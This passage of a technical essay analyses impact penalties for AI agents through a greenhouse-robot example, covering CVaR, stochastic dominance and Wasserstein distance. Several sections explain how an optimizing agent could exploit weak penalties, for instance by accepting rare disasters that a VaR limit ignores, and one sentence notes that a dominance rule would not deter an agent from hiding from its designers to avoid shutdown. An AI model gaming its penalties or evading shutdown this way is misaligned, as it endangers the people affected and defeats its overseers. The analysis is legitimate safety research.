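Financial firms have used tail limits for decades, so finance offers some evidence of how optimizers respond to them. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out the best strategy for a risk-averse investor under such a limit. The investor wants as much wealth as possible on a certain date, but the probability that this wealth falls below a set floor can be at most α.

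In moderately bad markets, the investor buys just enough protection to end exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which together have a probability of exactly α, the investor buys no protection, because it costs the most there and the limit doesn't depend on how large a loss is. The investor spends the savings on the rest of the strategy, and so loses more in the worst markets than an investor with no limit would.

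Basak and Shapiro calculated losses for a floor at 90% of initial wealth under various other assumptions. In the worst markets, the investor with the VaR limit lost 1% to 10% more than an investor with no limit, and often two to ten times as much as an investor whose expected losses below the floor were limited. The limit on expected losses made that investor buy some protection for the worst markets too. It isn't a CVaR limit, though, because it covers all losses below a fixed floor instead of a fixed share of the worst outcomes.

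Bank regulators came to a similar conclusion after the 2007–09 financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) criticizes the old rules, which set capital by value at risk, for ignoring losses with a probability below 1%. The committee says this created "perverse incentives" to hold positions that were safe except in extreme conditions. The revised rules use expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. For typical portfolios, this is about as strict as the old 99% value at risk, but expected shortfall rises when the extreme losses get bigger.

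The committee requires banks to calculate expected shortfall for a period of market stress, and to use a separate stress test instead for risks with too little price data.

There is little evidence yet of how banks behave under the new measure. It applies only to trading desks that use the bank's own models, and banks can choose a standard formula instead. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that the Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already follow the new rules, chose the standard formula. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect a planned reform to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly.

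### From investors to AI agents

Basak and Shapiro's investor takes large losses in the worst markets because the limit doesn't restrict their size and avoiding them costs money, not because the investor wants to cause them or deceive a regulator. An AI agent that maximizes task reward minus a penalty has the same incentive whenever the penalty ignores part of the distribution and protecting that part reduces task reward.

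The robot's losses may not fall in the same part of the distribution as the investor's. The investor leaves the very worst markets unprotected because market prices make protection most expensive there. The greenhouse robot faces no such prices. It will neglect the outcomes where care would slow the crate down most, which may or may not be the worst ones.

An AI agent could also do more damage than the investor in the outcomes that VaR ignores. The investor dislikes risk and has their own wealth at stake, so their losses don't grow much beyond those of an investor with no limit. The robot's task reward depends only on the crate, so under a VaR penalty at 5% it would have no reason to save even one seedling in the worst 4.9% of runs. We therefore can't predict what such an agent would do from the investor's modest increase of 1% to 10%.

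CVaR removes the incentive to ignore how bad the tail is, but it still allows trade-offs within the tail. Neither Basak and Shapiro's model nor the banks' record so far tests this. The case against a single CVaR level is based on calculations like the one for option B.

### CVaR over many steps

So far the robot has made one choice, and a single calculation has settled the matter. When an agent acts many times, the best policy for CVaR may depend on its history. The reason is visible in another formula for CVaR:

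CVaR_α = max_b { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − Z, 0)] }

Here Z is the total reward and b is a threshold. For a fixed b, the agent does best by minimizing its average shortfall below b, which requires knowing how much reward it has already collected.

Suppose the threshold is 40 seedlings and the robot, which sends its trays away every evening, has one tray left. It can grow 8 seedlings for certain or take a gamble that yields 20 or nothing with equal probability. If it has already delivered 32, the sure 8 leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 4. If it has delivered only 20, the sure 8 leaves a shortfall of 12 and the gamble leaves an average of 10. The best choice therefore depends on how many seedlings the robot has already delivered, even though the greenhouse looks the same in both cases.

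CVaR can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with a level of 10%. After its first move, an agent receives 2 points with probability 90%. Otherwise it must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that gains 1 point with probability 90% and loses 2 points with probability 10%. At the start, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those in which the agent faces this choice. Gambling would average 0.7 points in those runs, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it faces the choice, however, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is the loss of 2 points, so it takes the sure 0.

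An agent can keep to its plan by changing the CVaR level as it goes. In the example, the level would rise from 10% to 100% after the unlucky first move, because every outcome still possible at that point is in the original tail. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) points out that the right sequence of levels isn't easy to work out.

Alternatively, the agent can nest CVaRs by applying CVaR to the next step's CVaR, and so on for each later step. This is consistent but can be extremely cautious. In a second example by Gagne and Dayan, such an agent accepts a sure loss of 4 points to avoid a loss of 5 that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening even after an unlucky first move. They also compared the three approaches in a grid world where an agent can walk to a goal worth 3 points or quit and lose 2, and loses 15 if it slips into lava.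 At a level of 18%, the agent that adjusts its level always heads for the goal. The agent with a fixed level sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips towards the lava, and the agent with nested CVaRs quits at once.

A popular 2015 planning method for CVaR adds the current risk level to the state and then plans step by step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this method can fail to return the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. Godbout and Durand traced the failure to the method's estimate of CVaR, which can be above the policy's true CVaR but never below it. In an impact penalty, an overestimate for the agent's action would hide part of the harm.

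A designer can avoid much of this by keeping AUP's auxiliary policies, which maximize the average, and calculating the CVaR of their total reward. These policies don't depend on the past, and their plans don't change over time. The agent then combines the penalty with its task reward as it would any other penalty.

The risk can still build up over time because the penalty is calculated separately at each step. Suppose the robot uses option B every week for a year, with new seedlings each time. At the 5% level, its penalty is zero every week, but the chance that at least one week ends with no survivors is 41%. Applying CVaR once to the whole year's outcome would cover the accumulated risk if the designer chose an outcome that reflects it, such as the number of seedlings alive in the worst week.

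### Training agents with CVaR

Recent experiments show how hard it is to learn from the tail, although they use CVaR as the agent's main objective rather than in an impact penalty. Moghimi and Ku trained agents to land a spacecraft in simulated wind and to trade an asset whose price tends to return to its average. They compared three objectives: the mean, CVaR at 20%, and an equal mix of the two.

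| Objective | Landing: mean | Landing: worst 20% | Trading: mean | Trading: worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.4 | −8.1 | 1.43 | −1.36 |
| CVaR at 20% | 22.3 | −13.5 | 0.56 | −0.21 |
| Half of each | 31.7 | −2.9 | 1.11 | −0.68 |

In trading, the agents behaved as expected, and those trained on CVaR had the best tail. In the landing task, they had a worse tail than agents trained on the mean, but this ranking is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 11 to 21 points. Moghimi and Ku attribute the worse tail partly to "blindness to success", a known problem in which an agent that looks only at its worst runs learns nothing from its good ones. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also reports that using only the worst runs can slow learning significantly.

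Liu and colleagues applied CVaR to language models because a limit on average harm lets very safe responses offset harmful ones, as good outcomes offset bad ones in AUP. Their method trains one model for a range of levels, so a user can choose the level later. In each training round, they draw a set of prompts and a level for each, and the model writes several responses. A second network estimates the threshold b for each prompt and level. Responses that score below the threshold count more in the update, especially at low levels.

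Liu and colleagues tested the method on models with 70 million, 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. A single model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level, and setting the level through the model's parameters worked more reliably than describing it in the prompt. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall from the best achievable CVaR at a level between two trained ones is at most ε + 2Lh. Here ε is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, h is the widest gap between neighbouring levels and L is a constant. Godbout and Durand advise against training one policy for all levels, but they object to policies that update the level at every step, whereas Liu and colleagues keep it fixed for the whole response.

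The method calculates CVaR separately for each prompt but still averages the results over prompts, so a better tail on one prompt can offset a worse tail on another. If a few prompts lead to most of the serious harm, a designer would need to measure the tail over prompts as well.

Rare failures also seldom appear in the training data. At a level of 1%, about one response in a hundred belongs to the tail. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a sampler to produce low-scoring responses, which gives the model many more examples of what to avoid.

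## Comparing by stochastic dominance

A designer can require that an action not lower CVaR at any level, instead of choosing a few levels. This requirement is a form of stochastic dominance, a ranking of two distributions that every decision-maker of a given kind would agree on.

### First and second order

One outcome distribution dominates another at first order if its cumulative distribution function is nowhere higher and somewhere lower:

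F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t

This means X is never more likely than Y to end at or below a given number of seedlings. *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) also states the condition in terms of decision-makers. X dominates Y if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every utility function u that never falls as the outcome rises. Everyone who likes more seedlings at least as much as fewer therefore ranks X at least as high as Y, whatever their attitude to risk.

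Option D dominates doing nothing at first order, since its worst outcome is 70 seedlings and the best outcome of doing nothing is 60. First-order dominance can't rank options A, B and C against doing nothing. The signed area between two cumulative curves is the difference between the means, so two different curves with equal means must cross.

Second-order dominance compares the area under each curve up to a threshold b:

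∫₋∞ᵇ F_X(t) dt ≤ ∫₋∞ᵇ F_Y(t) dt for every b

This area is the average shortfall below b, E[max(b − X, 0)]. Now only decision-makers who are also risk-averse have to agree, meaning those who value each extra seedling no more than the one before.

| Average shortfall | Below 40 | Below 50 | Below 60 | Below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Option A | 20 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
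| Option B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 50 |
| Option C | 0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Option D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Doing nothing dominates options A and C at second order, because its shortfall is never larger than theirs. Neither doing nothing nor option B dominates the other, because option B has more shortfall below 40 but less below 50. Two cautious customers could therefore disagree about option B. A customer who can use up to 50 seedlings gets an average of 49.5 from option B and 47.5 if the robot does nothing. One who can use only 40 gets an average of 39.6 from option B, compared with a certain 40 from doing nothing.

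### Every CVaR level at once

Second-order dominance is the same as having a CVaR at least as high at every level. One direction follows from the threshold formula for CVaR, multiplied by α:

α · CVaR_α(X) = max_b { αb − E[max(b − X, 0)] }

If X has no more shortfall than Y at any threshold, the expression in braces is at least as large for X at every b, and so is its maximum. The other direction uses the reverse formula:

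E[max(b − X, 0)] = max_α { α · (b − CVaR_α(X)) }

The expression in braces adds up how far the worst share α of runs falls below b, counting runs above b as negative. It is largest when that share contains exactly the runs that end below b, and its value is then the shortfall. A higher CVaR at every level therefore means a smaller shortfall at every threshold.

Option B has a lower CVaR than doing nothing at levels below 5%, a higher one between 5% and 95%, and a lower one between 95% and 100%. A designer who checked only the 5%, 50% and 100% levels would have found no loss.

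Higher orders of dominance compare powers of the shortfall. Dominance at one order implies dominance at the next, as *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) notes, so higher orders can rank more pairs. At fourth order, which uses the cube of the shortfall, doing nothing dominates option B. For example, the average cubed shortfall below 50 is 250 for doing nothing and 1,250 for option B. However, fourth-order dominance applies only to smoother utility functions, such as the square root, and not to those of the two customers, which have a sharp corner. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) shows how to check dominance at any order using finitely many conditions instead of infinitely many.

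### Two rules a designer can write

The more permissive rule is to reject an action if the baseline dominates it. At second order this rejects options A and C, but an optimizer can easily get around it. Dominance requires a mean at least as high, so the baseline can't dominate any action with a higher mean. If an action kills every seedling 49.9% of the time and saves all 100 otherwise, its mean is 50.1, and the rule accepts it. In the greenhouse, the rule accepts such a gamble only if the chance of losing everything is below 50%, because no outcome is above 100. Without that limit on outcomes, the rule could accept almost any chance of disaster if the best outcome were good enough.

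The first-order version is even weaker because it rejects an action only if, for every threshold, the action is at least as likely as doing nothing to fall short. An action that kills all 100 seedlings 99% of the time and saves them all otherwise would pass, because doing nothing never leaves more than 60 alive.

The stricter rule accepts an action only if its outcome distribution dominates or equals the baseline's. This blocks any new chance of an outcome below the baseline's worst. Doing nothing never results in fewer than 40 seedlings, so an acceptable action can't have even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. This holds at every order of dominance. The rule therefore rejects options A, B and C and the pipe route with the grow lamp. At second order it accepts a controller that never fails, because every risk-averse customer prefers a certain 50 seedlings to an uncertain 40, 50 or 60.

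However, the strict rule does not limit gains. It allows option D and, unlike AUP, does not discourage an agent from hiding from its designers to avoid being switched off. An agent could acquire any amount of money or computing power as long as no auxiliary goal became harder to achieve.

The rule also forbids most useful actions, because nearly everything an agent does makes some goal slightly harder. In the vase example, the harmless detour lowered the attainable utility for standing by the window from 8 to 7, so the rule forbids it. In the test worlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent could never finish its task, because finishing leaves no attainable utility for any auxiliary goal. A designer could exempt particular goals, but would have to know in advance which ones matter.

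Checking each goal separately still misses changes that make goals fail together. Connecting two greenhouses to one heater doesn't change either greenhouse's distribution, so the strict rule accepts it. Adding the number of surviving greenhouses as a goal is enough to detect this change. That number is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 before the change, and 0 or 2 with equal probability afterwards. The mean is the same, but the baseline dominates the shared heater at second order.

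Researchers have also defined dominance for several outcomes jointly, but this version is harder to compute. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) requires dominance to hold only for weightings within set bounds, and proves that a single CVaR calculation then covers all of them.

### From a verdict to an amount

Dominance gives a yes or no, whereas a penalty needs a number to subtract from the task reward. One candidate is the size of the violation, the area by which the action's cumulative curve lies above the baseline's:

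∫ max(F_action(t) − F_no-op(t), 0) dt

For second-order dominance, the designer could use the largest rise in average shortfall at any threshold or the largest fall in CVaR at any level. The table gives all three measures in seedlings. It includes a loaded coin, an action that kills all 100 seedlings 45% of the time and saves them all otherwise, so a mean of 55 survive.

| | First-order violation | Largest rise in shortfall | Largest fall in CVaR |
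|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Option B | 2.8 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Option C | 6.7 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Option D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller that never fails | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded coin | 20 | 20 | 44.4 |

All three measures penalize the loaded coin, although the baseline doesn't dominate it. They also give option B a higher penalty than the controller that never fails, so the robot can't lower its penalty by adding a small chance of disaster, which it could do with the energy distance.

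The shortfall and the largest fall in CVaR differ most on rare disasters. Option B has a 1% chance of losing 40 seedlings, which raises the shortfall by only 0.4. With the scale of 50 and λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.005, too little to deter the robot. Using the largest fall in CVaR makes the penalty 0.54, but it would be just as large if the controller failed one time in a million. A designer who wants a penalty between these two has to decide how quickly it should shrink as a disaster becomes less likely.

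Leshno and Levy's almost-dominance uses a ratio instead. They compare a sure dollar with a gamble that pays a million dollars 99% of the time and nothing otherwise. Neither dominates, because someone might have no use for more than one dollar. To capture what "most" decision-makers would choose in such cases, they divide the area that violates dominance by the total area between the two curves, and accept the gamble if the ratio is below some ε, which must be less than 1/2. They prove that this is equivalent to ignoring every utility function whose steepest slope is more than 1/ε − 1 times its shallowest (19 times, for ε = 5%). As ε approaches 1/2, only linear utility functions remain, and the rule becomes a comparison of means.

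*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls the smallest ε for which almost dominance holds the minimum violation ratio. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses violation ratios to compare language models, partly because exact dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample. But a ratio is a poor impact penalty. Options A, B and C all have a first-order ratio of exactly 1/2, because with equal means the areas on the two sides are equal. Gains also lower the ratio without reducing the harm. If option D came with a 1% chance of killing every seedling, its violation would be 0.4 out of a total area of 30, a ratio of 1.3%, and a designer using ε = 5% would accept it. The size of the violation avoids this problem because gains elsewhere don't change it.

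More seriously, almost-dominance leaves out the preferences of people with "extreme" utility functions. Leshno and Levy's example is a function that is flat above a certain level, which fits the customer who needs forty seedlings. Impact penalties are meant to protect goals the designer hasn't thought of, and this customer's could be one of them. Leshno and Levy's second-order version also has a technical fault. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to the main theorem about it and corrects the definition.

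### Dominance constraints in training

A designer can also keep dominance as a constraint and let the optimizer find the best action that satisfies it. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, showed that the Lagrange multipliers of such a constraint, which act as penalties for violating it, are concave utility functions that never decrease. An agent under a second-order constraint therefore acts as if its task reward included an extra, curved reward for the outcome, like the square-root goal, but this curve comes from the optimization, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The standard method adds roughly as many variables as the square of the number of possible outcomes, or about 10,000 for each goal in the greenhouse.

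Language-model training now uses a relaxed version of this idea. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its responses. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a second network that scores how harmful each response is, and limits the average of this cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a comparison of the whole cost distribution against that of a reference model, the one they started from. If Q(q) is the q-quantile of cost, the new model has to satisfy

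∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

They can also give some quantiles more weight, for example only the most harmful ones, which corresponds to CVaR.

This constraint requires a total improvement of at least κ but allows some quantiles to get worse. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model could lower the cost by 11 for 99% of responses, raise it by 500 for the worst 1%, and still satisfy the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees an improvement of κ in the corresponding risk measure if no quantile gets worse, and report that this worsening typically approaches zero during training. An impact penalty should limit the worsening directly, because that is the harm it is meant to prevent.

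Their experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters. The cost network classified 93% of responses as safe after Safe RLHF, 97% with the CVaR weighting, 92% with equal weights and 88% with the weight on a single quantile. The CVaR version improved the tail of the cost distribution but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF. On harmful prompts from a separate benchmark, another language model rated the CVaR version's response better 29% of the time and the Safe RLHF response better 25% of the time, with the rest tied. These rates varied by 7 to 8 points between training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The results support giving the tail more weight. They are weaker evidence for dominance itself, because the version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost.

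### Background noise

A dominance test can reduce to a comparison of averages if the measured outcome includes a lot of unrelated randomness. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that if X has a higher mean than Y, some noise Z, independent of both, makes X + Z dominate Y + Z at first order. If the means are equal and X has the lower variance, some independent Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z at second order.

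The reason is visible in the gap between the two cumulative curves once the noise is added:

F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) · f_Z(s − t) dt

Here f_Z is the density of the noise. Where this density is almost flat over the range of X and Y, it multiplies every part of the original gap by about the same number. The integral is then roughly that number times the difference in means. That difference is positive, so the integral is positive too, even though the original curves crossed.

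For dominance, this has to hold at every s, including values in the tails. Noise with a limited range therefore isn't enough in general. Normal noise isn't either, because its density falls by a larger factor with each equal step away from the centre. The noise needs thicker tails, such as exponential ones, but only a little of it has to have them. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise that is drawn from a normal distribution with a probability of about 99% and has an overall standard deviation of $3,525. With this noise, taking the gamble dominates declining it. A designer who tests for dominance with a finite number of runs could hardly tell such noise from a normal distribution.

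In the greenhouse example, suppose the designer counts the living seedlings in the whole district, and this total varies for reasons unrelated to the robot. If this noise has exponential tails on both sides and a standard deviation of 350, the loaded coin dominates doing nothing at first order, so even the strict rule allows a 45% chance of killing every seedling in the greenhouse. Measuring the size of the violation doesn't solve the problem, because the same noise lowers option A's first-order violation from 22.5 to about 2.3. With enough noise of the right kind, the test ranks actions by their means, or by their variances if the means are equal. Option B has the same mean and variance as doing nothing, so neither theorem applies to it.

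Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discovered the same effect independently and considers it an advantage. He proposes that a choice is rational whenever no other option dominates it at first order. Uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains makes this rule much less permissive than it seems. One of his examples is an option that causes one death with probability 1/2 and saves two lives with probability p. Maximizing the expected number of lives favours the option if p is above 0.25. With background uncertainty that has exponential tails and a 95% range of 500 lives either way, the option dominates doing nothing once p is above about 0.2523. Tarsney also proves that dominance requires much more background uncertainty when the higher mean depends on a tiny chance of an enormous gain, so his theory doesn't force anyone to accept such long shots. This is a good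 result for someone who wants a theory of rational choice that mostly agrees with expected value, but it is a defect in an impact penalty, because the designer turned to dominance to detect gambles that expected values miss.

The designer can avoid this problem by measuring the effect before the noise is added. One way is to choose a local outcome, such as the seedlings in this greenhouse rather than those in the district. With a simulator, the designer can also hold the unrelated events fixed, compare the two distributions for each fixed set of events, and average the violations. Each set of events shifts both cumulative curves by the same distance, so the loaded coin's violation stays at 20.

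This works only for randomness that the action can't influence or offset. If the designer also fixed the weather, the controller that never fails would lose its advantage under second-order dominance. It would have a violation of ten seedlings in every good week and get no credit for the ten it saves in every bad week.

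## Comparing whole distributions by Wasserstein distance

A dominance test ranks two outcome distributions, but a designer can also measure how far apart they are. An early proposal for doing this, by Armstrong and Levinstein, compares the probability of each possible outcome separately. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how much the outcomes differ from each other.

### Comparing cell by cell

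The baseline in their proposal is a world in which the AI is never switched on. Any complete description of a world either includes a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero on one side of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe worlds only by their long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Worlds with the same values belong to the same cell. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

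R = max |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|

They want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

The maximum can miss a large change that is spread over many cells. Suppose the world would end up in one of 1,000 equally likely cells without the AI, and the AI moves it to one of 1,000 others. Everything that could have happened is now impossible, but no cell's probability has changed by more than 0.001. With billions of variables, there are more cells than particles in the reachable universe. Most cells therefore have a tiny probability without the AI, so the penalty is large only if the AI concentrates probability in a few cells. A powerful AI with a definite goal might do that, but one that wrecks the world in unpredictable ways would receive almost no penalty.

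*The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier post on the same idea, adds up the changes over all cells. In the example, the sum is 2, the highest possible value. Half of this sum, the total variation distance, is the share of the probability that has to move.

Neither version measures how far the probability moves. With one cell for each number of surviving seedlings, the results are:

| | Largest change in a cell | Share of probability moved |
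|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Option B | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Option C | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Option D | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Controller that never fails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Options A and D have the same total variation, even though A kills every seedling half the time and D saves thirty more. Option B also has the same total variation as a controller that never fails, and its largest change in a cell is even slightly lower than the controller's.

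The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common way to compare distributions, is no better here. It is infinite whenever an action makes possible an outcome that is impossible under the baseline, as all four options do.

### Effects that nobody can predict

Armstrong and Levinstein calculate both probabilities from the AI's own predictions, so that the AI gets almost no penalty for effects whose direction nobody could have predicted. Suppose an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but Alice's predicted chance of winning was about the same whatever the AI served, so the penalty is close to zero. They think this is correct, because many minor events could swing an election that close.

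As with averages, the AI has to estimate the two probabilities first and then subtract. Otherwise, according to the earlier post, it would expect almost any action to move a hurricane somewhere.

A commenter on that post predicted that an AI with a cell-based penalty would spread nanotechnology across the world to cancel such butterfly effects. Another replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving a few electrons hardly changes the probability the AI assigns to any particular event, so the AI has little to cancel.

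Arbital's *Low impact* raises the harder objection that a penalty on only foreseeable effects may let an AI release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Whether it does depends on which variables the penalty measures. If the poison will kill ten people in a city of a million, each resident's risk rises by only 0.00001, but the AI can predict ten extra deaths. A penalty based on the number of deaths would reflect all ten, while one based on the largest change in any resident's risk would barely increase.

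Another concern raised on Arbital is that an AI might steer a hurricane on purpose, since whatever it does will rearrange the air anyway. Comparing distributions deals with this case because the distribution of places a hurricane could strike is very different from one concentrated on a chosen town, even if the AI would have disturbed the weather in both cases.

### Moving probability from one outcome to another

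Wasserstein distance is the least total probability times distance needed to turn one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. A transport plan Γ(x, y) specifies how much probability goes from outcome x to outcome y, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

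W = min_Γ Σ Γ(x, y) · d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between outcomes x and y, such as the difference in the number of surviving seedlings. The amounts moved from each x must add up to the probability of x under the baseline, and the amounts moved to each y must add up to the probability of y after the action.

When the outcome is a single number, the cheapest plan matches the worst runs with the worst runs and the best with the best. The distance is then the area between the two cumulative curves, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) illustrates:

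W = ∫ |F_action(t) − F_no-op(t)| dt

For option A, the worst quarter of runs moves from 40 to 0, the next quarter from 50 to 0, the third from 50 to 100 and the best from 60 to 100. The distance is the average move, (40 + 50 + 50 + 40)/4 = 45 seedlings. For option B, 1% of the probability moves from 40 to 0, 1% from 60 to 100, 24% from 40 to 50 and 24% from 60 to 50, so the distance is 0.02 × 40 + 0.48 × 10 = 5.6. The distance is 13.3 for option C and 30 for option D.

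With the scale of 50 and λ = 0.67, these distances reduce the task reward by 0.60 for option A, 0.08 for option B, 0.18 for option C and 0.40 for option D. A robot with a safe route worth 0.95 would choose it over all four. If the safe route were worth 0.9, the robot would choose option B.

A transport plan is also a joint distribution of the outcome X after the action and the outcome Y after doing nothing. Wasserstein distance is the lowest value of E|X − Y| over all such distributions, so the designer doesn't have to choose one, and doing nothing has a distance of zero. For the pipe route with the lamp, the distance is 8.9, while E|X − Y| is 10 under shared weather and 13.6 with independent draws.

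However, the transport plan with the least total movement may not match how each person's outcome changes. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments that both raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%. Both have a distance of 0.3 from no treatment, although one of them kills some patients who would have lived without it.

The Wasserstein distance is also related to dominance. The area where the action's curve lies above the baseline's is the total downward movement, which is the first-order violation from the previous section. The area where it lies below is the total upward movement. The upward movement minus the downward movement is the change in the mean, and their sum is the Wasserstein distance. For option A, both movements are 22.5, so the mean doesn't change and the distance is 45.

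For any one goal, the Wasserstein penalty is therefore at least as large as the AUP penalty before scaling. If all the movement is in one direction, the two are equal. Without the lamp, the pipe route has a penalty of 5 under both. Wasserstein distance stops gains from cancelling losses, but it doesn't increase the penalty for a pure loss.

### The largest difference in expected value

Wasserstein distance can also be written as a comparison of expected values:

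W = max_g { E[g(X)] − E[g(Y)] }

The maximum is over all functions g that change by at most one point per point of outcome. This is called the dual form.

For option A, the best function is the distance from 50, g(x) = |x − 50|. Its average is 50 after option A and 5 after doing nothing, a difference of 45. For option B, the best function is 40 at 0 seedlings, 0 at 40, 10 at 50, 0 at 60 and 40 at 100, with straight lines between these points. Its average is 10.6 after option B and 5 after doing nothing, again a difference of 5.6.

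A Wasserstein penalty therefore still compares averages, as AUP does, but over a much richer set of goals. With a fixed list of goals, the optimizer could avoid the penalty by looking for an action that left the average for every goal unchanged. In the Wasserstein penalty, the goal depends on the action the agent has chosen, so the penalty is zero only if the action leaves the whole distribution unchanged.

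Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a similar maximum over a set of utility functions and suggested that an AI could choose a set likely to include anything humans might care about. Wasserstein distance avoids that difficult choice by including every function whose slope is within a limit.

But the slope limit is an assumption about what people value. Suppose a customer values the fortieth seedling at 50 points and every other seedling at nothing. An action that moves a quarter of the probability from 40 seedlings to 39 shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.25, but it lowers the expected value for this customer by 12.5 points. In general, if a goal's value can change by up to L points per seedling, its expected value can change by up to L times the distance.

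### What a small distance guarantees

Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an action's Wasserstein distance from doing nothing is at most ε, it changes the mean by at most ε and CVaR at level α by at most ε/α. The first bound follows from the dual form, because the outcome itself is one of the allowed functions. The second holds because the quantiles that CVaR averages can move by at most ε in total, and averaging divides this total by α.

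They also prove that the variance can change by at most 4Hε if outcomes lie between 0 and H. This bound is loose in the greenhouse. With a budget of ε = 1, the bound allows a change of 400, but an action within the budget can raise the variance from 50 to at most 110.

*A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) shows that the CVaR bound is tight, meaning that some distribution within the budget reaches it. In the greenhouse, an action can use a budget of 1 to lower the worst 5% of runs from 40 seedlings to 20, which lowers CVaR at 5% by 20, the full bound of 1/0.05. At the 1% level, the bound would be 100 seedlings, which guarantees nothing because the baseline's worst outcome is only 40.

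Under Wasserstein distance, an agent also can't reduce its penalty by splitting a large change into small ones. Moving 10% of the probability by 50 seedlings adds 5 to the penalty, whether the agent does it at once or in ten steps of 1%, each compared with the distribution just before it. Under the energy distance, the same change adds 1 in a single step but a total of only 0.1 in ten steps, because that measure squares the change in probability.

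### Rare disasters within the budget

A possible disaster increases the Wasserstein distance by its probability times how far it is from the outcome it replaces. The worst outcome of the baseline, doing nothing, is 40 surviving seedlings. Moving probability from that outcome to 0 survivors therefore creates a chance of losing every seedling with the smallest increase in distance. Each 1% moved adds 0.4, so a limit of 1 allows a 2.5% chance that every seedling dies.

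*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gives a general rule for continuous baselines. The highest probability of a bad event that a budget allows is the baseline probability of landing in the event or within a certain distance of it. The budget determines that distance. If the baseline harvest is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 kilograms, a budget of 1 allows the probability of total loss to rise to the baseline probability of a harvest below about 40.5 kilograms, which is again about 2.5%.

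Rare disasters still add little to the penalty when a penalty replaces the budget. Of option B's distance of 5.6, only 0.4 comes from the 1% chance that every seedling dies. Another 0.4 comes from the chance that all of them live, and the other 4.8 comes from protecting the seedlings from the weather. A controller that never fails has a distance of 5. The robot therefore can't lower its penalty by adding option B's risk to that controller, although it could under the energy distance. But avoiding the risk lowers the penalty by only 0.008 of the task reward.

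### Higher orders

The designer can make long moves more expensive by raising them to a power p before averaging:

W_p = ( ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹_action(u) − F⁻¹_no-op(u)|ᵖ du )^(1/p)

The root at the end converts the result back to units of seedlings. As p grows, the result approaches the length of the longest move in the plan, no matter how little probability moves that far. The last column gives this limit.

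| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 45 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 50 |
| Option B | 5.6 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 40 |
| Option C | 13.3 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 40 |
| Option D | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Controller that never fails | 5 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 10 |

At higher orders, the distance between option B and the controller that never fails is much larger, and a fixed budget allows less risk. With a budget of 1, the chance of losing every seedling can be at most 2.5% at order 1, one in 1,600 at order 2 and about one in 2.6 million at order 4.

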